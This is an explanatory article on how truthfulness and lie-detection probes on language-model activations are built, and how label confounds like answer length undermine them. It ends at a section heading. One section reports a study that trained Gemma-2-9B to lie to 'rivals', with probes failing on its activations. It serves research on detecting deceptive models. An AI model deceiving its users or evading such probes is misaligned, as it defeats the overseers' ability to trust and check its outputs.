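# Validity of truthfulness probes when true and false labels differ in more than truth

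## How a truthfulness probe and its labels are made

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and returns a score for how likely a statement or answer is to be true. Researchers build them because a model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so the text alone is little help in telling them apart. If the numbers inside the model differ between true and false sentences, a probe could flag false ones without anyone looking up the facts. An early example is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell presented in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023).

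A truthfulness probe is trained on examples labelled "true" or "false", and it picks up whatever separates the two groups. That may be truth, but it may also be a confound, which is some other property that differs between the groups, such as length. What a probe measures therefore depends heavily on how its labels were made.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. OPT-6.7b, one of the two models that Azaria and Mitchell used, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a sentence of eight tokens yields 256 activations from which the builder of a probe has to choose.

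Most researchers use the activation at the last token, because in these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole sentence. They choose the layer more by trial. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose theirs with a swapping experiment. They ran a model on a prompt ending in the statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", replaced one activation at a time with the saved one, and recorded how far each swap shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the statement's last word and full stop. For LLaMA-2-13B, they chose layer 15 at the full stop. The largest differences between activations at the last word sometimes reflected which word it was, with statements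 ending in "China" clustering together whether true or false.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector $\theta$, which points in some direction in the space of activations; this is the truth direction. For an activation $h$ the raw score is $\theta^T h$, and the probe classifies the example as true when the score is zero or more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, compare two common ways of finding $\theta$. Logistic regression picks the weights that minimise

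$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta^T h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(\theta^T h_i)\right)\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true-labelled example and 0 for a false-labelled one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The sum grows when a false-labelled example gets a high score or a true-labelled one a low score, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights to shrink it.

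The mass-mean probe needs no fitting procedure. It averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

with $\mu^{+}$ the average over true-labelled examples and $\mu^{-}$ the average over false-labelled ones. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, that true statements averaged (3, 1) and that false ones averaged (1, 1). Then $\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}$ is (2, 0). A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) lies at (0.5, 3) relative to the midpoint of the two averages, so its raw score is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73.

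Marks and Tegmark give a reason for preferring the simpler method, the difference of averages, to logistic regression. If a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This helps classify the training examples, but it turns $\theta$ away from the direction that encodes truth, which the difference of averages avoids. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, they add the correction back separately by scoring with $\sigma(\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}^T \Sigma^{-1} h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class averages. The argument assumes that the other feature varies independently of truth. If that feature correlates with the label, the class averages differ in it too, and $\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}$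 includes that difference.

Papers usually report either accuracy or AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random true-labelled example scores above a random false-labelled one, with ties counting half. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false-labelled example scores above every true-labelled one. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the score chosen as the cutoff between "true" and "false".

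### Four sources of labels

The cleanest labels come from sentences that researchers construct. For their "cities" set, Marks and Tegmark filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" from a geographic database, using cities of more than 500,000 people and leaving out city-states and names that two cities share. Each city gives one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and the database and template determine the labels. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, because otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would usually be true and the ending alone would predict the label. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses an even simpler construction, in which "The capital of France is" continues with either "Paris" or "Berlin", and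 reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on it.

A supplied answer is one that the dataset's makers write and feed to the model after a question. The standard source is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), whose 817 questions target imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model is likely to produce because people often write them. For the question "Where is Walt Disney's body?" the true reference answers include "Walt Disney's body was cremated after his death", while the false ones draw on stories that it lies frozen or under a Disneyland ride. Lin, Hilton and Evans chose the labels themselves, using Wikipedia or another listed source for the true answers and web searches for misconceptions for the false ones. An outside validator who tried to pick the true answer from each of 100 pairs disagreed with them on 7%, though they think the validator's own mistakes inflated that figure.

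For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 30,000 examples from existing datasets of question answering, dialogue and news summaries and kept the right answer that came with each. They then had ChatGPT write two plausible but wrong answers and choose the better one. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's is "Labour Party". An answer is labeled "true" because it came from the source dataset and "false" because ChatGPT was told to write a wrong one. The two classes therefore have different authors, which is an obvious possible source of confounds. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which probes the last token on both TruthfulQA and HaluEval, finds that answer length alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA and 0.610 on HaluEval's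 dialogue part.

A model-generated answer is one that the probed model writes and somebody then grades. In the main task of TruthfulQA, for example, the model writes a full sentence, and a human evaluator who does not know which model wrote it assigns one of 13 categories. Each category has a fixed truth score, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as true. Lin and colleagues found a close match in meaning among their reference answers for about 80% of answers, so the references determined most of the labels. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model scores 0 for "seven years of bad luck" and 1 for either "You smash a mirror" or "I have no comment".

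HaluEval also includes 5,000 ChatGPT replies to ordinary user requests, each labeled by majority vote among three human annotators. The annotators marked 977 replies as containing hallucination, which Li and colleagues define to include unverifiable and irrelevant content as well as false content. If researchers probe a different model on these replies, they are again using supplied answers, because that model did not write them.

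In datasets for lie detection, the label depends on an instruction as well. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies labelled "honest" or "lie". In the setting used for training, a reply is a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, answers incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. If a model places Paris in France when asked plainly and in Italy when told to deceive, the second reply is a lie. The label therefore depends on the prompt, the facts, and the model's behaviour under a different prompt.

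### SAPLMA, an early probe

Azaria and Mitchell used constructed statements for training and model-generated ones for a further test. Their training set has 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies), they built sentences from tables and took the false values from other rows. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is the true version and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" is the false one. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and their opposites, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 that at least one of two human annotators questioned.

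SAPLMA is a small nonlinear neural network, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, that reads the activation at one layer of the model. The nonlinearity may matter little, since the later paper on quantized models compared linear and nonlinear versions in twelve settings and found AUROC differences of at most 0.01. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, to stop the probe from learning facts about a topic instead of something general. At the best layer, the average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b. An identical classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 54%, so the wording, at least as BERT encodes it, was not enough to match those accuracies.

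For the further test, OPT-6.7b generated 245 factual statements, and three human judges checked them on the web. The probe's accuracy fell to 64% at the best layer, although its AUROC was 0.76. Accuracy was low largely because of the classification threshold, which led the probe to classify about 70% of the statements as true when the judges accepted just under half. Resetting the threshold using 30% of the statements raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

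Azaria and Mitchell write that the probability a language model assigns to a sentence correlates with sentence length and word frequency. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, apply this claim to the probes instead. Sentence probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive words, so every extra word and every rare word lowers it. "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" is far less probable for OPT-6.7b than "Humans don't need water", yet SAPLMA gives the first 0.90 and the second 0.03. Comparisons like this one, on a short list of sentences, show that the probe is not simply a copy of sentence probability, but they are too few to establish that its scores are free of length effects. Other researchers soon found that the probe failed on statements containing "not".

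### Truth, belief and honesty

The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper refers to lying, the text refers to what the model "believes", and the labels record facts about cities and elements. These are different targets. Truth is a relation between a statement and the world. A model believes a statement, in the thin sense that applies to a language model, if it treats the statement as true. A response is honest if the model sincerely puts forward what it believes.

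Suppose that a model consistently answers, when asked plainly, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. (It is Canberra.)

| Situation | Sentence | True? | Believed? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks plainly | "Sydney is the capital" | No | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt tells the model to deceive the user | "Canberra is the capital" | Yes | No | No |
| The user openly asks for a wrong answer | "Canberra is the capital" | Yes | No | No deception, since the user asked for it |
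| The model only reads the sentence | "Sydney is the capital" | No | Yes | Does not apply |

A perfect truth probe and a perfect belief probe would give opposite scores to any statement the model is wrong about. Most datasets contain no such statements. Liars' Bench excludes them from its instructed lies by requiring that the model otherwise answer correctly. Marks and Tegmark chose statements so simple that the models very likely represent them correctly, and they use "truth" to mean factuality alone, setting aside deception and compliance with requests to answer wrongly. This is a sensible way to study one thing at a time, but a high score on such data doesn't establish whether a probe tracks truth or belief.

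Belief is the hardest of the three to label, because nobody can look it up. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates honesty from accuracy, acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. It counts a model as holding a belief when its replies stay consistent across related questions, and it finds that larger models pass this check more often. Schouten and colleagues treat a probe's output as the model's degree of belief, but concede that this is difficult to separate from what people commonly believe. Cooney argues in *Did you lie?* (2026) that a proper test of lie detectors needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and he trained 13 models with hidden beliefs for this purpose. Role-play makes labeling harder still. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, points out that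 when a model takes on the persona of a conspiracy theorist, it is unclear whose truth a probe should follow.

### What construct validity asks of a probe

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Anxiety and intelligence cannot be measured directly, so a tester cannot compare a questionnaire with the real quantity. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl published a paper on construct validity in psychological tests, which is the degree to which a measurement tracks the property it is named after. They proposed that the tester spell out how the property should relate to other things one can observe, and then check those predictions. Campbell and Fiske added in 1959 that testers need both convergent evidence, that different ways of measuring the same property agree, and discriminant evidence, that the measure does not agree too closely with measures of something else.

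Convergent evidence for a truthfulness probe would be success on true and false statements quite unlike those it was trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts, and in the two larger models the probes scored above 95% on statements about Spanish–English translations. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA that reached 82% on that benchmark but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets.

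Discriminant evidence has to rule out a specific alternative to truth, such as plausibility. A probe may only register how probable a text is to the model. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual texts that end in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These plausibility probes did well on the translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 in LLaMA-2-70B. They did worse than chance on some sets where probable statements tend to be false, such as negated ones. The models' activations therefore carry information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot separate truth from closely related properties, such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because their statements are all uncontroversial.

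## Why labels that agree with truth leave the probe's meaning open

Even when every label in a training set is correct, the labels may not determine what the probe measures. A small calculation shows how much a confound matters.

### Two features and one label

Let $t$ be +1 for a true example and −1 for a false one. Let $c$ be +1 or −1 according to a confound, such as whether the answer is long or short. Each value of $t$ and each value of $c$ covers half of the examples. The correlation $r$ is the average of the product $tc$, so $c$ matches $t$ in a share $(1+r)/2$ of the data. Suppose that truth shifts the activation along a vector $u$ and the confound shifts it along a vector $v$:

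$$x = t\,u + c\,v + \text{noise}.$$

Among true examples $c$ averages $r$, so the average activation is $u + r v$. Among false examples it is $-u - r v$. The mass-mean probe subtracts one from the other:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = 2(u + r v).$$

The factor of 2 does not affect any ranking, but the term $r v$ does. The confound enters the truth direction in proportion to its correlation with truth, even though every label is correct.

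Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2, and let $r = 0.5$. With negligible noise, the score is $(u + 0.5v)\cdot(tu + cv) = t + 2c$, which takes four values.

| Truth $t$ | Confound $c$ | Share of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −3 |

Three quarters of the true examples score 3 and outrank every false one. The other quarter score −1 and outrank only the three quarters of false examples that score −3. The AUROC on ordinary data is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. The two middle rows are the conflict cases, where truth and the confound predict opposite scores. Every false example in these rows scores 1 and every true one scores −1, so the AUROC on them is 0.

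A text-only baseline that detected $c$ perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.75 on the same data. The probe's AUROC would be clearly higher, even though it would still rank every conflict case backwards.

The reversal happens whenever $r|v|^2$ is greater than $|u|^2$, which here means $r$ above 0.25. At $r = 0.2$ the score is $t + 0.8c$, and even the conflict cases are ordered correctly. The reversal thus depends on both the correlation and how strongly the confound shifts the activation, so even a weak correlation can cause it if the confound is prominent.

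### What a correction for covariance can repair

Marks and Tegmark's correction, the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, shrinks the probe's weight on directions along which activations vary a lot within a class. As long as $r$ is below 1, some true examples have $c = -1$, so the confound does vary within each class. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, the corrected direction is proportional to

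$$u + \frac{r\sigma^2}{(1-r^2)|v|^2 + \sigma^2}\, v.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the weight on $v$ falls from 0.5 to less than 0.002, and the score is almost exactly $t$. Logistic regression can do much the same, because it also adjusts to the conflict cases in the training data.

The repair gets harder as $r$ approaches 1. At $r = 0.99$, only five examples in a thousand are conflict cases. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the corrected score is still about $t + 0.44c$, which ranks the conflict cases correctly. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, it is about $t + 3.67c$, which reverses their ranking again. These figures assume that the builder knows the covariance exactly, but in practice the builder would have to estimate it from data with only five conflict cases per thousand examples.

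At $r = 1$, every training activation is $t(u+v)$ plus noise, and the covariance contains only the noise, so it can't help separate $u$ from $v$. No other fitting method can do better, because someone who wanted a truth probe and someone who wanted a confound probe would give it the same activations with the same labels and get the same probe back. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The probe might follow truth on new data, but its training data can't show that it will. The same problem can arise for any two properties that agree throughout training, such as an answer's correctness and the model's own judgement of it.

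Marks and Tegmark object that logistic regression can tilt away from the direction that encodes truth, and the same objection applies to this repair. If truth lies along $u = (1, 0)$ and the confound along $v = (1, 1)$, a classifier can ignore the confound with weights $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles to $v$. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish this kind of separating direction from the direction along which an activation would have to move for the model to treat a true sentence as false, which here is $(1, 0)$. High accuracy is evidence only about the separating direction.

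### Perfect aliasing in a game with allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two candidate labels agree on every training example, and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letter assigned to each value is redrawn on every trial. When L stands for 0 and K for 1, the paper's labels are as follows.

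| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer that the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter is first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, translated back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They predict the bit, not whether a given answer is true.

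On ally trials the truth and action labels are identical, so $r = 1$. Fitting a truth probe and fitting an action probe on those trials is the same computation and yields the same scores. On rival trials each label is the opposite of the other. Swapping the two classes turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, and therefore, on rival trials,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{action}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

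A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of truth scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The labels alone guarantee that the two scores sum to 1. Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found deviations no larger than rounding error, which confirms that the code works but provides no new evidence about language models.

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for answering allies truthfully and rivals falsely. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, truth probes fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three separately trained copies of the model. Probes fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three copies.

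The mixed probes can still recover the true bit linearly, so an AUROC near 0 on a deceptive model does not show here that the model has stopped representing the truth, though it may have learned to hide it. The mixed probes are also not just the ally-fitted probes with the sign flipped. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed and ally-fitted probe directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. Nor could a probe produce the true bit for both allies and rivals from a weighted sum of only the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the role reverses the relation between the prescribed answer and the true bit.

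Aliasing doesn't determine whether a probe fitted on ally trials will fail on rival trials, and in the experiments some failed and others worked. In all five models that Jayabahu trained to near-perfect deception of rivals, these probes had AUROCs of 0.056 or less at the final layer. In two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969. Results also varied by layer, even though the labels were the same at every layer. In all three copies of Gemma-2-9B, the probes still worked on rival trials at layer 16 and started to fail around layers 24 to 26 of 42.

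Some of the gain from mixed fitting may come from extra training data rather than from separating the labels. The mixed probes had 700 training examples, against about 350 for the ally-fitted ones, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Mixed fitting also needs deceptive examples with known true answers, and someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving may not have them.

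The more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a perfect probe may be detecting a copy carried forward from the prompt rather than what the model believes. Jayabahu tested this with a bit that the model had to work out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. On a Gemma-2-9B that was instructed, but not trained, to deceive rivals, mixed probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas the stated bit had been readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has been shown only for the stated bit.

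A model also might not use a bit that a probe can read from its activations. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to know whether truth is harder to read with one prompt or model than another. They can fit a new probe in each condition, or fit one probe and apply it unchanged across conditions, as a frozen probe. Jayabahu shows that this choice can determine the result.

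The test used Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, and 15 versions of the system prompt that differed in their instructions for treating rivals. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one reference version's ally trials and then frozen, had AUROCs ranging only from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14 versions.

On one version's rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both had classified that version's held-out ally trials perfectly. Ordinary validation could not have distinguished the two probes, because the truth and the prescribed answer match on ally trials and many different directions separate the classes.

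Two of the wordings led the model to lie to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Most of that gap comes from the fitting and not from a loss of information in the activations, but a researcher who had seen only the refitted scores might have concluded that certain wordings cause such a loss.

Frozen probes have a weakness too, because they test only whether one particular direction still works, while refitted probes test whether any linear direction does. Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the reward-trained Gemma model's stated-bit task and applied it to the task where the model had to infer the bit. Its score fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Both kinds of score are worth reporting when comparing prompts or successive versions of one model. Comparing two unrelated models usually requires refitting,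 since a weight vector fitted to one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. The difference between their scores then reflects differences in both the models and the fits, and if the training labels are aliased, the contribution from the fits can be very large.

### Looking for truth without labels

One could try to avoid the problem with labels by training a probe without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS turns each yes–no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.

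A linear probe maps the two halves of pair $i$ to probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$, and training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2.$$

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is the confidence loss, which penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but give a loss of 0.25, and 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.65.

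The probe's score for a question is the average of $p_i^+$ and $1 - p_i^-$. The loss does not determine whether a high or low score means "Yes", because it is the same when $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are 0.1 and 0.9 as when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation, though they also describe a way to choose between the two without labels.

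Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They took this as early evidence that a probe can recover knowledge stored in a model when the model's output is wrong.

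The argument for calling the result knowledge is that few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss itself does not support this argument. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total loss is zero, the lowest possible. The animal probe answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?".

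Their other theorem applies to any CCS probe, good or bad. Replacing both $p^+$ and $p^-$ with one minus their values on a chosen set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged, once the original confidence term is corrected for a bias towards low probabilities. So for any CCS probe and any pattern of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

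The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues state this explicitly, and they rely mainly on experiments to make their case.

### What unsupervised probes found instead

In the simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews to be classified as positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They also tried two generic methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. All three methods classified the reviews well until the words were added, when their accuracy fell to chance. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed", as did a substantial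 number of the CCS runs, with 100% accuracy.

A more realistic version inserted a statement of opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

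In a subtler test, Alice stated no opinion on the final example. Instead, the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS runs matched the wrong answer she would give on company texts but stayed accurate on the others. PCA and k-means still tracked the correct topic, so this evidence is weaker.

A probe can track Alice's opinion instead of truth because one half of each contrast pair repeats her word and the other half contradicts it, so agreement with Alice switches between the halves exactly as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may be tracking her belief or only whether two words match. The result with "banana" is harder to explain because the word appears in both halves and should cancel out. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a feature that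 both halves share can still produce one that differs between them. This would happen if, for instance, the effect of the word "positive" on the activation depended on the word that follows it.

Logistic regression with the correct labels did well in all of these experiments, although the reported accuracy is on its own training data. The two-feature calculation explains the contrast with the unsupervised methods. Alice's opinion was random, so its correlation with truth was 0 and a difference of class averages would contain none of it. An unsupervised method has no labels to average over. If truth and a confound both switch within each pair, with lengths 1 and 2 as before, the variance is 1 along $u$ and 4 along $v$, so the top PCA direction is $v$. Randomising a confound therefore protects a supervised probe from it, but an unsupervised probe can still detect the confound instead of truth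 if the confound is large enough.

CCS also tends to find large features. Schouten and Bloem trained it on activations from Llama-2-7b with one of its two loss terms removed. Average accuracy on five datasets was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, close to the full method, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss encodes the logical structure of truth that was supposed to justify CCS, but it contributes relatively little to the method's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem show that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which activations vary most. This fits the finding of Farquhar and colleagues that CCS and PCA gave the same predictions more often than two independent methods of their accuracy would.

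Schouten and Bloem also found a distraction that nobody had planted, in COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS did little better than chance on it. They computed a ranked list of directions that switch within the contrast pairs. The top direction separated unpleasant options, such as dinner guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as the guests being gracious. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Several directions of similar strength in such a list suggest that the pairs differ in more than truth.

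Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a better method would avoid the problem. They discuss a reply from Burns, that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so one could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. But predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what many different groups and people believe, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as knowledge is. Extra consistency conditions would rule out a feature that tracks the word "Banana" but not one that tracks Alice's opinion. This is a conjecture about future methods, but it identifies a real difficulty, since logical consistency cannot distinguish between two consistent points of view.

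Later tests support the pessimistic view. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and school mathematics problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense, as one would expect if the loss depends on the size of the distracting feature.

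Canavan and colleagues tried to detect factual correctness in political statements, but nearly every method that had no labels for the task tracked political leaning more closely. One of these was a supervised probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers, so correct labels on an easy task were not enough to make the probe track mainly correctness in political statements. Only ensembles built from many PCA directions did better, and no technique was reliable across all the tests.

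Methods that don't use probes also depend on what is prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. The algorithm did no better than random guessing when the intended rule was that the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun.

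## Wording and length differences between true and false answers

True and false answers often differ in style because they have different authors. In HaluEval's question-answering part, ChatGPT wrote the false answers but not the true ones. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues observe in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) that the true answers are mostly short names and the false ones long sentences. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues report in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) that the true answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2.

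In TruthfulQA, true and false answers differ because of the subject matter. True answers to questions about misconceptions tend to be denials or hedges, while false answers tend to be dramatic claims. For example, one question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. The true answer is that nothing happens, and the false answers are that you fall in, drown or fall in love with yourself. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 of the 790 true answers that Namjoo and colleagues examined and in none of the 790 false ones.

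Many TruthfulQA questions also have several false answers that make the same claim in different words. Lin and colleagues included these paraphrases to make it easier to grade the answers models write.

### How style reaches the activations

Activations contain traces of an answer's length, even when the probe isn't given a word count. A last-token probe reads from a later position when the answer is longer, and models encode position in their activations. The type of token also differs, since an answer that is only a name ends on that name, while a full sentence usually ends on a full stop.

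Some probes use a summary over all the tokens of an answer, which can make length even easier to detect. Suppose a feature takes random values between 0 and 1, unrelated to truth. Its largest value averages 0.67 over two tokens and 0.92 over eleven, so a probe given the maximum could separate short answers from long ones. A probe given the average could instead separate full sentences from names, because sentences include many words like "the" and "was" and names do not.

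Hedges such as "may" or "usually" are tokens with their own activations, and later tokens take in information from them. Exaggeration can also affect activations through its meaning. In the COPA dataset, the strongest direction that Schouten and Bloem found separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. If false answers tend to describe unpleasant outcomes such as drowning, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers will include some of that direction.

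Paraphrases affect a probe through its training set, since a single activation doesn't show whether an answer has near-copies elsewhere in the dataset. A misconception that appears in five wordings counts five times in the average for the false class. If some of those wordings end up in the test set, the probe can also score well by recognising a claim it was trained on. Keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this overlap.

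### HaluEval and HaluBench

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses only an answer's words or length, not the model's activations. Volodichev and colleagues found that word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on HaluEval's 10,000 question-answering examples. These examples make up two thirds of HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 answers from six sources. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.720 on the full collection, so any study that reuses HaluBench also has this length difference between true and false answers.

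To remove the length difference, Volodichev and colleagues kept equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers at every word count. Length then scored exactly 0.500 on HaluEval, but only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers remained. On the reduced HaluBench as a whole, length scored 0.586, and shorter answers were now slightly more likely to be wrong.

They also trained a classifier on TF–IDF features, which count the words and word pairs in an answer and give more weight to rare ones. The table compares these baselines with linear probes on the activations of four Qwen3 models. All figures are AUROCs on held-out test answers.

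| Dataset | Word count | TF–IDF | Probes on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluBench, unfiltered | 0.727 | 0.842 | Not reported |
| HaluBench, length-balanced | 0.580 | 0.663 | 0.792–0.846 |
| RAGTruth QA | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.855–0.869 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.574 | 0.658 | 0.775–0.807 |

The TF–IDF classifier scores 0.842 without seeing the document or the question, even though the task is to judge whether the document supports the answer. Balancing the lengths removes more than half of the classifier's advantage over chance. The probes still score well above the text baselines on the balanced data, so length and word frequencies do not explain all of the probes' performance. But the labels record whether a document supports an answer, which can differ from whether the answer is true, because a document can be wrong or lack support for a true answer.

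### Length in model-generated answers

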